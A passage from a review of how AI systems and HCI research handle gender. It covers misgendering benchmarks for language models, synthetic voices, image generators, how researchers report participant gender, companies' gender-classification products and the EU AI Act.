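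Sitaram and colleagues used these comments to write separate instructions for 42 languages and dialects. Under the German instructions, for example, the model should use the asterisk sparingly, and only if the user has already used it. They then had GPT-4o summarise invented meetings with and without the instructions. The instructions reduced misgendering in every language without making the summaries worse. This is good evidence that neutral wording need not spoil a text if developers adapt it to each language. Meeting summaries are fairly formal, though, and the same wording might sound stranger in a story or a message to a friend.

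### Measuring misgendering

The simplest tests use templates, which are sentences with a blank for the pronoun. *MISGENDERED* (Hossain and Dev, 2023) first states a person's pronouns and then asks models to fill the blank. In one template, Aamari's pronouns are "xe/xem/xyr/xyrs/xemself", and the model should complete "___ rarely showed any emotion" with "Xe". "Xe" is a neopronoun, a recently coined alternative to "he", "she" and "they". Models of the time averaged 34.2% accuracy on "they" and its other forms, and 7.7% on neopronouns.

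Two years later, Tang, Ding and colleagues repeated the test with newer models in *Do They Understand Them?* (2025). The table shows how often each model filled the blank correctly for four of the pronouns.

| Model | he | she | they | xe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.3% | 95.2% | 98.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90.2% | 94.1% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.3% | 86.4% | 94.2% | 71.5% |
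| Qwen-Turbo | 88.8% | 88.8% | 64.4% | 55.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.0% | 15.7% | 24.0% | 46.5% |

The best models had almost solved the test by July 2025. DeepSeek failed even with "he", so its low scores probably do not reflect an inability to handle pronouns. It may have misinterpreted the task, since its accuracy on "they" rose to 99.7% when the request included a few worked examples.

Tang and colleagues also asked models to infer a person's gender from a sentence containing a name and a pronoun. When the sentence paired a female name with "he", Claude Sonnet 4 chose "male" only 41.7% of the time. The researchers treat such errors as bias towards names. But pronouns do not prove gender, so a benchmark that accepts only "male" as correct rewards an inference that a careful system should avoid.

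A template that mentions only one person is also easier than most real writing. A test from 2024 added a sentence about another person with a different pronoun, as in "The plumber said he was tired. The customer said she was early. The plumber said ___ would return." According to *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), one such sentence cut the models' accuracy by 34%, while people made almost no errors.

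In *GRUFF*, Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam (2026) expected German to be easier because the article and noun also indicate which pronoun is right. The models they tested still often repeated the second person's pronoun. Most of these models were small or several years old, but *GRUFF* cites another 2026 study in which reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, barely beat chance in English texts about several people. Developers of meeting-summary software should therefore test it on conversations between people with different pronouns.

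Free continuation is closer to how people use chatbots. In TANGO, a 2023 test by Ovalle and colleagues, the model continues an opening such as a sentence about Casey, an actor who uses "they". A program then checks the first pronoun in the continuation. This check can flag correct text and miss errors. If the model writes "The director said she admired Casey", the program reports an error, although "she" is the director. If the model writes "They moved to Paris, where he found work", the program misses the "he".

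Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues checked whether templates and free continuation give the same results in *Agree to Disagree?* (2025). They converted three existing tests so each could be run both ways on six models. In the template version, they put each possible pronoun in the blank and recorded which sentence the model rated most probable. The two methods disagreed on 20.2% of cases, and on 24.2% of cases with "xe".

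Agreement on about 80% of cases sounds better than it is. If two unrelated tests each pass 90% of answers, they will agree on 82% of them by chance:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

A correlation corrects for this, with 0 meaning no relationship and 1 meaning perfect agreement. The correlations between the two methods ranged from −0.05 to 0.18 for MISGENDERED and from 0.40 to 0.76 for TANGO. A model's template score may therefore be a poor predictor of which pronouns it will use when it writes freely.

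Two of the researchers also read 2,400 continuations and found problems that the program was not designed to detect. Some models avoided pronouns by repeating the person's name. Llama-70B did this especially for people who used "xe", although it used other pronouns correctly. The program counted such answers as correct, but a reader might notice that the model treated one group differently. Other models added gendered words. Given a prompt in which Elizabeth used "he/him", some still wrote that "Elizabeth is a girl".

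Subramonian and colleagues recommend testing a system the way people will use it. For a chatbot, that means testing long conversations and having people read at least a sample of them. Using another language model as the judge is cheaper, but Sitaram and colleagues found that its judgments of misgendering did not always match those of native speakers.

### What people think of the answers

Correct pronouns do not guarantee a good portrayal. In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, Gaba, Wall and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT 3.5 write 160 short texts about people doing ordinary things, such as buying a car. The requests were split equally among a man, a woman, a non-binary person and "a person". ChatGPT always used "they" for the non-binary characters. When the request mentioned only "a person", it used "she" in 22 of 40 texts and "he" in 15.

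The non-binary characters' problems were often about their gender. Thirteen of their 40 texts mentioned misgendering, and one character liked a car because its versatility reflected "their fluid identity". The men's problems were mostly about work.

The researchers showed a selection of these texts to 25 people, nine of whom were non-binary or trans. Several of the nine found the portrayals of non-binary characters condescending or stereotyped. They were divided about the "person" texts: some liked the lack of assumptions, while others thought they left out non-binary lives. Several participants wanted chatbots to ask clarifying questions. The interviews give good reasons to avoid making gender the plot of every story about a non-binary person. But the texts date from February 2024, so Gaba and colleagues cannot show how often current models write this way.

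In *Revealed*, an investigation for the news site QueerAF, Parsons (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini framed trans people as a medical or legal issue in 94% of 504 answers. The investigators asked each chatbot 168 questions based on a survey of the site's readers. The 94% is weak evidence of how the chatbots framed their answers, because it includes any answer with at least one legal or medical term. An answer mostly about someone's family would count if it mentioned the NHS once, and some questions were about healthcare and policy, where such terms are hard to avoid. A better test would exclude the medical and legal questions and have readers judge the main subject of each answer.

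People also attribute a gender to the chatbot. In their October 2026 experiment, Fadaei and colleagues instructed GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Medium 3.5 to sound anything from "very masculine" (0) to "very feminine" (6). After each three-minute chat, participants rated the chatbot on the same scale. Chatbots instructed to sound "neither masculine nor feminine" received an average rating of 2.73, slightly on the masculine side of the midpoint, 3.

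The lean was small, but it suggests that telling a chatbot to be neutral may not make everyone perceive it as neutral. It does not show how people would rate a chatbot given no instruction about gender. Participants judged a chatbot's gender by its interests as well as its style. One rated a "very feminine" chatbot as slightly masculine because it knew about mixed martial arts. Others questioned their own reasoning, including a woman who had taken football as a masculine sign and then remembered that she had watched a game the day before.

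### Synthetic voices

The choice of voice is more personal for people who use speech-generating devices, which speak aloud the words a user types or selects, because others hear the device's voice as the user's own. *Lived Experiences of Power and Agency* asked non-binary users about this in two surveys a week apart. Only three people took part, so their answers show what some users want but not how common that is.

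One participant had chosen a voice "based on intelligibility and not identity". Another used a male voice with the pitch lowered, but had to use a voice that fitted worse before one of the apps allowed pitch changes. The participants asked for more gender options, regional accents and the ability to switch voices from moment to moment. One wanted a voice that people could not immediately identify as male or female.

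Weinberg, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and My Voice*, surveyed 53 users of such devices in eight countries. Non-binary and trans respondents consistently rated their current voices lower for matching their identity. The sample is still small, but the result agrees with the three participants' accounts.

Adding one "neutral" voice would not be enough. As *A Cross Community Agenda for Speech AI* (2026) points out, a voice that listeners find neutral may not feel like the user's own, and listeners may assign the wrong gender to a voice that does feel like the user's own. Designers can let users adjust pitch, accent and style separately instead of making them start from "male" or "female". Users also need to be able to keep the voice they choose. Weinberg, who led the survey with colleagues and has used speech-generating devices for over 13 years, had carefully refined an AI voice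 with an Argentine accent. When ElevenLabs updated its software, the voice began to change accent mid-sentence.

Ready-made voices offer few options beyond male and female. *Sexualised synthetic personas encode and amplify gendered power asymmetries through voice* (2026) examined ElevenLabs' voices for characters described as "flirty", "submissive" and the like. The lists were evenly split between male and female voices. In their initial search, the researchers found one gender-neutral voice, which belonged to an ageless being called "The abyssal echo".

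### Generated images

An image generator cannot avoid indicating a gender as easily as a chatbot can, because viewers will usually see a surgeon in a picture as a man or a woman. If the user has not specified a gender, the generator can vary it between pictures.

*Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compared generated pictures of people at work with US employment figures. On average, women's share of the pictures was 20 to 46 percentage points lower than their share of the workforce. If half the workers in an occupation were women, a 46-point gap would mean four women in every 100 pictures. The largest gaps were in occupations with nearly equal numbers of women and men, so the models did more than copy existing imbalances.

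The image generator SDXL was more skewed than both its predecessor, SD 1.5, and its successor, SD 3 Medium, so developers need to repeat the test for each version.

The language of a prompt can also affect the gender of the people in generated images. In *Beyond Content*, the image generator Flux drew men 86% of the time when a German prompt used a grammatically masculine noun, but drew women only 44% of the time when the noun was feminine. A German user who writes a masculine noun out of habit may therefore get pictures of men without asking for them. A generator could avoid this by offering a mixed set of pictures unless the user specifies a gender.

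## Whether researchers follow the guidance

HCI researchers wrote much of the guidance on gender for one another, so its effects should be easiest to find in their own papers. A reviewer could check papers from before and after 2018, when the first guidelines appeared, to see whether they report participants' gender, how the researchers obtained it, and whether any participants were non-binary.

### What a reviewer can learn from a paper

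Papers often leave out the details a reviewer needs. One might describe its sample only as "20 participants (10 women)". In *A Systematic Review of Participant Gender in 15 Years of HRI*, Lagerstedt, Winkle and colleagues recorded such a sample as ten women and ten people of unknown gender, and noted that the paper assumed two genders. When they calculated the balance of women and men, they counted the other ten as men.

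Some papers are vaguer still. Burtscher and Spiel describe a 2011 study of how well people feel vibrations on different parts of the body. The researchers analysed the results by gender but did not explain how they had asked about it. They stated the gender of only eight participants, all male.

When a paper mentioned no non-binary participants, Lagerstedt and colleagues could not tell whether nobody had chosen that option, the form had not included it, or the researchers had recruited only men and women. They ask researchers to report the number of people who chose each option, even when it is zero, and to explain any screening by gender.

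Zeros will be common even in well-run studies. In the 2021 Canadian Election Study, about 0.5% of respondents gave a gender other than man or woman. At that rate, the chance that a random sample of 20 people includes at least one of them is

1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 0.095

About nine in ten studies of this size would therefore include nobody from the group, however carefully the researchers worded the question. Counting the papers with non-binary participants is a poor way to measure whether researchers follow the guidance. Counting the papers that offered a non-binary option is better, if the papers report this.

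### Why a rise would not prove that the guidance worked

Suppose that 10% of papers reported offering a non-binary option in 2017 and 40% did so in 2022. The HCI guidelines might have caused the rise, but researchers who had never heard of them could also have copied changes made elsewhere in those years. Canada, for example, added a question about gender to its census, and recruitment companies revised their forms.

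A comparison group would help separate the causes. If some conferences began requiring a non-binary option, their share might rise from 10% to 40% while the share at other conferences rose from 10% to 30%. The requirement would then account for about 10 of the 30 points, assuming both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Checking which papers cite the guidelines is easier but less reliable, because researchers can follow advice without citing it, or the reverse.

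Reviewers also have to allow for the delay between designing a study and publishing it. The guide to survey questions came out in 2019, so it can have influenced few of the papers at the 2020 human-robot interaction conference. Researchers submitted those papers in autumn 2019 and had designed their studies earlier.

### Counts up to 2021

The main count of participants' gender in HCI research is *Diagnosing bias in the gender representation of HCI research participants* (2021), by Anna Offenwanger and colleagues. They interviewed 13 HCI researchers about how bias arises, then recorded participants' gender in 1,147 CHI papers from 1981 to 2020.

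Women were persistently under-represented. Their representation fell over time in studies that recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a website where people do small tasks for pay. They were also less well represented in research on virtual environments and physical interaction than in research on families and the home.

Non-binary people rarely appeared in the CHI papers, and those who did were often set apart as "other". Because it takes time to publish a study after designing it, the results from Offenwanger and colleagues are best read as describing practice before the guidance could have had much effect.

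Lagerstedt and colleagues used the same software and coding rules on all 684 full papers from the main human-robot interaction conference between 2006 and 2021. They measured the balance between women and men in each study as

(women − men) / (women + men)

A score of 0 means equal numbers of men and women. The average was −0.085, which means nearly 20% more men than women, and the gap did not appear to be narrowing.

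This formula leaves out everyone who is neither a woman nor a man. A study with ten women, ten men and five non-binary people scores 0, the same as one with ten women and ten men. The researchers acknowledged this limit and counted non-binary participants separately.

The years 2020 and 2021 were the only ones in which more than two papers included any non-binary participants. Seventeen papers did so across the two years. Non-binary people made up 0.18% of all participants described in 2020 and 0.46% in 2021. The 2021 figure is close to the share in the Canadian Election Study, so it does not by itself show that researchers were turning non-binary people away. It may also be too high, because the reviewers counted everyone listed as "other" as non-binary, and some of those people may have declined to answer.

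The papers' wording is clearer evidence. Only six of the 17 used a specific term such as "non-binary", while the rest used the kind of catch-all category that the 2019 survey guide advised against. *Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?* (2023), a review that also covered the 2022 conference, likewise found almost no reporting of non-binary or trans participants.

Some researchers who work on search engines and recommendation systems follow the guidance on self-identification but not the guidance on non-binary options. *Much Ado About Gender* examined 598 papers from 2017 to 2021, of which 73 used gender as a variable. In 53 of these, people reported their own gender for at least some of the data. But 62 of the 73 used only two categories without acknowledging that others exist, and none properly accounted for non-binary people. A few added labels such as "unisex", which can describe a product but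 not a person's gender.

The high rate of self-identification may not mean that the guidance worked. Many of the papers reported user studies or surveys, where asking participants is the easiest way to learn their gender. Some of the 53 papers used public datasets, and the reviewers had to assume that the people in those datasets had stated their own gender.

Research on language processing had similar faults. *Much Ado About Gender* reports that a review by Devinney and colleagues (2022) found plenty of work on gender bias but few papers that considered non-binary genders or drew on gender theory. Researchers working on gender bias were already interested in gender, so a lack of interest cannot explain the omission.

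### Counts from 2022 onwards

There is less evidence on whether HCI researchers have followed the guidance since 2021, even though it has had more time to take effect. The main gap in the evidence overall is that no count of participants' gender across CHI papers seems to cover 2022 to 2026, although one may exist.

The nearest substitute is a broader comparison by Salehzadeh Niksirat, Goswami and colleagues, *Changes in Research Ethics, Openness, and Transparency in Empirical Studies*. They checked random samples of 118 papers from CHI 2017 and 127 from CHI 2022 against 45 criteria. In the 2017 sample, 87% of papers described participants' demographics, compared with 93% in 2022, a difference that could be due to chance. This criterion covers demographic details in general, so a paper could meet it without offering participants a non-binary option.

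Over those five years, the shares of CHI papers that reported ethical approval, participants' consent and how much participants were paid all nearly doubled. The field can therefore change how it reports studies, so an inability to change would not fully explain slow progress on gender.

One sample of papers dates from before the guidelines and the other from after, and Salehzadeh Niksirat and colleagues published their materials, so someone could reread the same papers to see how they handle gender. With samples of this size, a rise from 10% to 30% in the share of papers offering a non-binary option would be clear, but a rise from 10% to 15% could easily be chance.

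Narrower sets of papers show signs of change. *Cruising Queer HCI on the DL* (2024), a review of how HCI research treats LGBTQ+ people, found that researchers were increasingly reporting a third gender category. Several papers from the 2020s even stated "non-binary: 0", as Lagerstedt and colleagues recommend. But the review covered papers relevant to LGBTQ+ people, so it can't show how common these practices are in HCI as a whole.

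Adding gender categories did not always improve them. Some papers reviewed in *Cruising Queer HCI on the DL* gave totals such as 20 male, 15 female and 1 transgender, so a reader cannot tell whether the last person was a man, a woman or non-binary. Other papers went back to two categories, "male" and "not male", often in research on sexism or menstruation.

Speech technology has also begun to change. *Beyond the binary* (2024) reviewed 107 papers from a ten-year period and found that 86% treated gender as binary and about 74% did not define it. Both practices began to decline in 2023, but each was still found in most papers that year. One year is too short to distinguish a trend from a temporary change.

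Gazidede's *Exploring Diversity in HCI Through Decades* (2025) compared the CHI proceedings of 2005, 2015 and 2024. Studies of LGBTQ+ people were more common by 2024 but remained a niche. Gazidede searched titles and abstracts for gender-related words. This measures how often researchers study gender, but it could miss a paper on another topic, such as keyboards, that follows the guidance.

### A comparison with psychology

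Reporting after new guidelines is more fully documented in psychology. The Sex and Gender Equity in Research (SAGER) guidelines (2016) ask researchers to report participants' gender, give results by gender and discuss them, and distinguish gender from sex. *Gender reporting across regions and time in psychological studies* (Chen, 2026) compared 699 articles in *Psychological Science* with these recommendations. The table shows the first and last years.

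| Practice | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported participants' gender | 83% | 89% |
| Gave results by gender | 28% | 34% |
| Discussed findings about gender | 15% | 25% |
| Went beyond two genders | 10% | 33% |

The last row shows the biggest rise, but Chen used a broad definition. An article could qualify by listing some participants as "undisclosed" or "prefer not to say", or by explaining why it used two categories. "Undisclosed" was the most common of these terms, in 41 articles, while only 17 of the 699 used "non-binary". Part of the rise may therefore come from researchers accounting more carefully for missing answers.

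It is also unclear how much of the change SAGER caused. Chen's data begin three years after the guidelines and cover a single journal, which encouraged authors to follow the American Psychological Association's advice on language about gender. That advice could have produced some of the same changes.

Many psychologists may never have had an editor ask them to follow SAGER. Cavanaugh and Abu Hussein (2020), in *Do journals instruct authors to address sex and gender in psychological science?*, read the instructions for all 89 of the association's journals. Only eight told authors to address sex or gender, and none asked them to do so in the results or discussion. If some of these journals have since changed their instructions, comparing them with the others could give much better evidence of what a requirement achieves.

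HCI reviewers would not want to copy every part of SAGER. Lagerstedt and colleagues found 101 papers that analysed the effects of participants' gender, mostly to rule it out as an alternative explanation for a result. They do not want such analysis to become routine, because researchers may use stereotypes to explain differences they had no reason to expect. Chance alone will produce some of these differences. If men and women do not really differ on any of 20 independent measures, testing all 20 at the usual 5% threshold still has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference:

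1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

A robotics paper can therefore report its participants' gender fully and have good reasons not to analyse it.

### What makes the guidance hard to follow

Most researchers recruit the people who are easiest to reach, which in human-robot interaction usually means people at their own institution, in the local community or on a crowdsourcing site. Of the 65 papers that used crowdsourcing, 56 used MTurk. Crowdsourced studies had a significantly lower share of women than other studies.

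Changing recruitment websites can replace one imbalance with another. In August 2021, a video about the recruitment company Prolific spread on TikTok and brought in about 30,000 new participants, mostly women in their twenties. Researchers can use Prolific's screening tools to recruit more non-binary people, but Lagerstedt and colleagues warn that targeted recruitment often makes members of small groups do a disproportionate amount of work for little pay.

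Researchers also have little time to read about gender. Burtscher and Spiel searched the ACM's guide to computing literature for abstracts containing the word "gender" and got almost 7,500 results. A researcher designing a robot arm who needs one demographic question will not read them. Conference page limits add to the pressure to cut details about participants, and Lagerstedt and colleagues suggest exempting those details from the limit.

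Researchers also inherit methods built for two genders. *Much Ado About Gender* cites Ekstrand and Kluver's research on the gender of book authors as an example. They recognised non-binary identities as valid, but their statistical method could handle only two groups. The review, which Ekstrand co-wrote, advises researchers to choose methods that work with more than two groups, even if their current data have only two, so that they can repeat the analysis when they get better data.

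Researchers who do collect fuller data on gender tend to drop non-binary participants from the analysis when there are only two or three. They can still include these participants in the description of the sample if doing so would not identify them.

Advice on design is harder to apply than advice on reporting. *Searching for Structure* found few articles with concrete recommendations for including gender in the design process. It combined the ideas in three publications into a set of questions for designers to consider, but concluded that putting them into practice would require more research. Survey questions are easier, because researchers can copy the wording from the 2019 guide in a minute. Vague advice may explain why few teams rethink a whole product, but it does little to justify a form that offers only "male" and "female".

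### Burtscher and Spiel's card deck

Burtscher and Spiel designed their cards for people without the time or background to start with the research literature. They read ten HCI papers closely, including Keyes's study of automatic gender recognition, and drew up recommendations for four stages of a project: designing the research, applying for funding, carrying out the study and presenting the results.

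Each card covers one recommendation, such as "Actively looking for what's missing", with a short explanation and questions for a team to discuss. The cards are in plain German. Footnotes explain terms such as "cis" and "trans" on every card that uses them, so nobody has to admit in front of colleagues that they don't know a word. An online version draws a card at random.

The team had planned to test the deck with research and teaching staff at their university, TU Wien. Instead, Burtscher tried it in September 2020 at a half-day online workshop, part of a summer programme in computing for women. Each of the five participants drew a card, worked alone on how it applied to their own project or job, and then discussed it with the group.

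The participants liked the idea, though several thought the cards were aimed more at academic research. One asked for a printable copy to use at work. Another, who had seemed sceptical about the need for more diversity, planned to question hidden assumptions more often. Only one person returned the feedback form, suggesting more examples and separate cards on subjects such as race.

Burtscher and Spiel describe this testing as limited. The workshop suggests that people can understand the cards and find something useful in them, but nobody checked whether the participants later changed a form or a study. The feedback also came from people who had signed up for a course on inclusive design, whereas the deck is meant for researchers who have never considered the subject. To test whether the cards change what researchers do, someone could give them to a random half of a group of new research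 projects and compare the questionnaires the two halves produce.

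## Whether products and law have followed the guidance

Most people come across gender questions and labels in commercial products and government forms. Since 2018, some companies and lawmakers have moved towards the HCI guidance and others away from it. A change that matches the guidance may have had another cause, such as a new law, bad publicity or the cost of keeping a feature. The reason an organisation gave at the time is useful evidence of the cause, especially when compared with what the law then required.

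### Google, Microsoft and Amazon

Google's Cloud Vision service returns a list of labels for what appears in a picture. On 19 February 2020, Google replaced the service's "man" and "woman" labels with "person". It explained in Google Cloud's *Vision release notes* that "a person's gender cannot be inferred by appearance" and that it wanted to avoid unfair bias. Google introduced new labelling models later in 2020 and in 2024 without announcing a return of the gendered labels.

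Guidance is the best-supported cause of this change. Google's reason closely resembles Keyes's argument, and the company cited no legal requirement. Scheuerman and colleagues had published their audit of commercial services, including Google's labels, a few months earlier, but Google did not name any research that had persuaded it. VentureBeat's *Google Cloud AI removes gender labels from Cloud Vision API* reports that Scheuerman welcomed the decision and believed Google was trying to set itself apart from its competitors. Google had already blocked gendered pronouns in another AI tool in 2018, so its concern predated the audit.

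Microsoft followed in June 2022, when it announced that its Face service would stop inferring gender, along with emotion, age, smiles, hair, facial hair and make-up. It closed these features to new customers immediately and gave existing customers until 30 June 2023 to stop using them. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*, customers could misuse such predictions to stereotype people, discriminate against them or unfairly deny them services.

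Google had objected that a person's gender cannot be inferred from a picture. Microsoft was instead concerned about what customers might do with the label, so it could keep the technology for uses it considered beneficial. It planned to continue using gender recognition in apps such as Seeing AI, which helps blind people.

Outside criticism is the best-supported cause of Microsoft's withdrawal. Hill (2022) reported in *Microsoft Plans to Eliminate Face Analysis Tools in Push for ‘Responsible A.I.’* that activists and academics had criticised face analysis software for years and that Microsoft acknowledged some of their concerns. Microsoft also said it had worked with outside researchers. This does not show whether research or publicity mattered more, because critics had made the same points in academic papers and in the press.

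Microsoft has since relaxed part of the policy. Its *Face detection, attributes, and input data* lists gender and emotion as retired, but age, smiles, hair, facial hair and make-up as limited. Customers can ask Microsoft for a limited feature if they want it for a responsible purpose.

Another Microsoft service, which writes captions for pictures, still assigns genders by default, as in Microsoft's example "a man pointing at a screen". Developers can change a setting to replace "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl" with "person". Microsoft's *Image Analysis transparency note* presents this choice as a feature for apps that describe pictures to people who are blind or have low vision, and advises against using the service to classify anyone by gender. But developers could still do so crudely by searching the captions for "man" and "woman". Microsoft could make neutral captions the default and still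 let apps for blind people request gendered ones.

Amazon still sells gender classification. AWS's *FaceDetail*, a reference page for developers, lists gender among the attributes that the Rekognition service can return for a face when developers request it. The sample output in AWS's *detect-faces* labels a face "Male" with 99.6% confidence.

Amazon has kept the gender label but tells customers how to use it. It explains in AWS's *Gender* that the service predicts "male" or "female" from physical appearance and that customers should not use the prediction to determine anyone's gender identity. It also recommends against using the label for decisions that affect a person's rights, privacy or access to services. An app that admits women by selfie, as Giggle for Girls did, would go against this advice, but the advice is not a ban.

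The use Amazon recommends is overall statistics, such as the percentage of women on a social media platform. At the rates from the 2019 audit, Amazon's service would label 99.4% of women and 4.6% of men "female". On a platform with 5,000 women and 5,000 men, it would count

0.994 × 5,000 + 0.046 × 5,000 = 5,200 women

The platform would report 52% women when the true figure was 50%. That may be accurate enough for some purposes, but asking members would avoid the error and count non-binary people too.

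Amazon's distinction between appearance and identity reflects the researchers' criticism, so the guidance probably influenced Amazon's advice. The company does not explain why it kept the feature.

### General models that do the same job

Customers who lose a gender classifier can often get the same labels from a general model. Alonso-Fernandez, Hernandez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking CLIP for Zero-Shot Face and Periocular Gender Estimation*, showed how little work this takes. They used CLIP, the 2021 model that compares pictures with written descriptions, and gave it pairs such as "a face photograph of a man" and "a face photograph of a woman". With I for the picture's list of numbers, and T(man) and T(woman) for those of the two descriptions, they calculated

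score = I · (T(man) − T(woman))

The dot means multiplying the lists item by item and adding the results. A score above zero means the picture is closer to the "man" description. With no training for this task, CLIP matched the dataset's labels for 95.5% of 11,299 front-facing photographs. The best specialised system the researchers cite scored 97.6% on pictures from the same collection.

CLIP did much worse when given only the area around the eyes. It labelled 99% of the males correctly but just 55% of the females, because many of the females' scores were slightly above the dividing line of zero. The researchers used labelled examples to choose a better dividing line, which raised accuracy for females to 88% and lowered it for males to 83%. This change removed most of the bias, but a developer who used CLIP without testing it would not know that it was needed.

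Models that answer questions in words can also infer people's gender. Elobaid (2026), in *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models*, asked four of them to do so from faces and, separately, from voices. The table shows how often their answers matched the labels in Casual Conversations V2, a newer version of Meta's video dataset.

| Model | Company | Faces | Voices |
|---|---|---|---|
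| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 97.5% | 99.6% |
| Gemma 3n | Google | 94.4% | 80.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 Omni | Alibaba | 95.0% | 91.5% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | Microsoft | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Phi scored 95.4% on faces from the first version of the dataset, so it can do the task under some conditions. On short voice clips from another collection, the four models' accuracy ranged from 22% to 89%. Elobaid counted refusals and unusable answers as errors, and these occurred only in the audio tests, so no model declined to label a face.

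Google's decision in 2020 therefore did not stop its customers from getting gender labels from another Google product, and the same is true of Microsoft's decision in 2022. The best-supported reason that the function has survived is that adding it takes little effort. A general model performs thousands of other tasks, so a customer who already has one can get gender labels by writing a sentence. Companies that want to apply their earlier decisions consistently would have to set rules for these models too, for example by making them describe "a person" unless the user has given that person's gender.

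### Survey software and the ACM's forms

In December 2018, Spiel and colleagues checked which gender questions popular survey software offered by default. SurveyMonkey's required question for members of its paid panel offered only "male" and "female". Researchers could add a box for written answers, labelled "other (please specify)" by default. They needed a paid account to make a text box appear only when someone chose "prefer to self-describe", as the 2019 guide recommends.

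Google Forms suggested "other" as the only alternative to "male" and "female", along with an option to decline, and allowed only one answer by default. Researchers could edit all of this, but Spiel and colleagues worried that they would treat the suggestions as official advice.

Nobody seems to have published a later comparison of the same products, so it is unclear how far their defaults have changed. It would be easy to repeat the check by creating a gender question in each product and recording the suggested answers, whether respondents can skip the question and whether they can choose more than one answer. The check should cover both free and paid accounts, because students and small organisations may have only free ones.

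The ACM's forms are the clearest case of guidance changing a product. Spiel and colleagues reported in 2019 that the ACM had updated its forms to follow their recommendations. This is their own account, and earlier public complaints about the CHI volunteer form probably also helped.

### What programmers know about gender data

Some programmers store gender as a Boolean, a variable with two possible values, true and false. In *Beyond the Boolean*, Bouma-Sims and Acar (2023) investigated how programmers handle gender. In June 2021 they searched 11 programming and design forums on Reddit for words such as "gender" and "non-binary", and collected 917 discussions with 11,021 comments. They also interviewed 15 programmers.

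Only 16 of the 917 discussions asked for or gave advice about gender data. Another 244 included code or descriptions of software that used gender. In 94 of these, it was clear how the software represented gender. Of those, 80 used a binary, nine added a third option, and five took their values from Facebook or Instagram. Many of the examples came from students' exercises, so they show what people practise while learning to program, but not how common each design is in finished products.

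People who asked for advice mostly got answers in line with the guidance. Links to articles about inclusive design were received much worse, especially on the larger forums. The busiest discussion, with more than 480 comments, was about Google's removal of gendered labels. Most of the programmers who commented opposed the decision, and some of the most popular comments suggested that "lunatics" or "inexperienced college grads" had taken over the company.

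The people interviewed were more open to the guidance. Seven of the 15 said that software should treat gender as a spectrum, and many of them suggested a text box. Just one wanted only two options. But programmers who agree to an interview about gender may be unusually interested in inclusion, and people may be more polite to an interviewer than on an anonymous forum.

Even these programmers had rarely thought about whether a program needed gender data. Eleven had worked with such data, and the use they mentioned most often was describing a product's audience. One had worked on a project for a telecommunications company and thought the law required the company to ask for customers' gender. Bouma-Sims and Acar could not find the rule he meant and suspected he had inferred it from the company's form.

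A programmer who had worked on a social network for trans people said the site asked for pronouns instead of gender. Members could tag their posts to find others like themselves, and could hide their accounts from people outside the site.

Bouma-Sims and Acar also describe a workplace website that used the gender field to choose each employee's default picture. An employee who was not fully open about being non-binary had selected "diverse", and the site displayed a silhouette that did not match how they presented themselves. The picture could reveal to colleagues what the employee had meant to disclose only on the form. Using the same default picture for everyone would prevent this.

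Lack of exposure plausibly explains many of these designs. Several interviewees needed time to work out answers to basic questions about gender data, and few seemed to have encountered them before. The researchers recommend teaching the subject in programming courses. That would reach people who don't read HCI papers, though it might not persuade those who have heard the advice and reject it.

### GenderMag

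Some software teams have adopted GenderMag (Gender-Inclusiveness Magnifier), a method that addresses differences in how people use software, not which genders a form should offer. Research has found that men and women differ on average in five traits: motivation for using technology, confidence with computers, attitude to risk, way of gathering information and way of learning.

The method represents these differences with three invented users, Abi, Pat and Tim. Abi avoids unfamiliar features and prefers step-by-step instructions, Tim has the opposite traits, and Pat has a mixture. A team goes through a task in its software and asks at each step whether, for example, Abi would know what to do and could tell that it had worked. A button that people can find only by experimenting is a problem for Abi and for anyone, of any gender, who works the same way.

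Hilderbrand, Perdriau and colleagues (*Engineering Gender-Inclusivity into Software*, 2018) worked with ten teams that were trying the method. They followed four at Oregon State University for nine months, and six at five companies on and off for nine months to three and a half years. One university team brought seven people to its first session and found problems in five of the 14 steps it examined. But it completed only one of its two planned tasks, so it handed later sessions to a group of three. Other teams saved time by examining one typical screen and applying the results to similar ones.

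One company team redesigned its search engine and tested it with users in a laboratory. The new version was more inclusive, and for almost every user trait it performed about as well as the old one or better.

The best-supported influence on how the teams used GenderMag is the time it took, since much of what they worked out was how to spend less time on it. Management support also mattered at the university, which had made diversity one of its main goals and paid a graduate student to help. All ten teams had taken an interest in the method, so the study can't show how an unwilling team would respond.

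A team could solve every problem it found for Abi and still require users to choose "male" or "female". If it tried to change that question, it would face some of the same difficulties. One team could not fix a confusing button because the button belonged to another company's software, and a developer who uses a ready-made sign-up page may likewise be unable to change its gender field. Some team members were also uncomfortable talking about gender and found it easier to discuss traits such as attitude to risk. Teams can use GenderMag this way, but they cannot redesign a gender question without talking about gender.

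### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates gender inference without banning it. The Act defines biometric categorisation as sorting people into categories by biometric data, such as measurements of a face or voice, and its preamble gives sex as an example of a category. Software that guesses gender from a first name or browsing history does not use biometric data, so the rules on biometric categorisation do not apply to it.

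Since February 2025, the Act has banned biometric categorisation that infers a person's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The European Commission's guidelines, published that month, confirm that the ban covers only a limited list of characteristics, and gender is not on it. A company may therefore sell software in the EU that claims to identify women from their faces, though not software that claims to identify gay people. Gender identity is not listed either, so the ban does not clearly cover software that claims to identify trans people.

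The Act also sets requirements on testing, documentation and human oversight for high-risk systems, which include those that categorise people biometrically by "sensitive or protected attributes". EU law protects people from sex discrimination, which suggests that gender counts as a protected attribute. But where the Act's preamble discusses this kind of categorisation, it refers to the GDPR's special categories of data, which include neither sex nor gender. A cautious company would assume that its gender classifier is high-risk.

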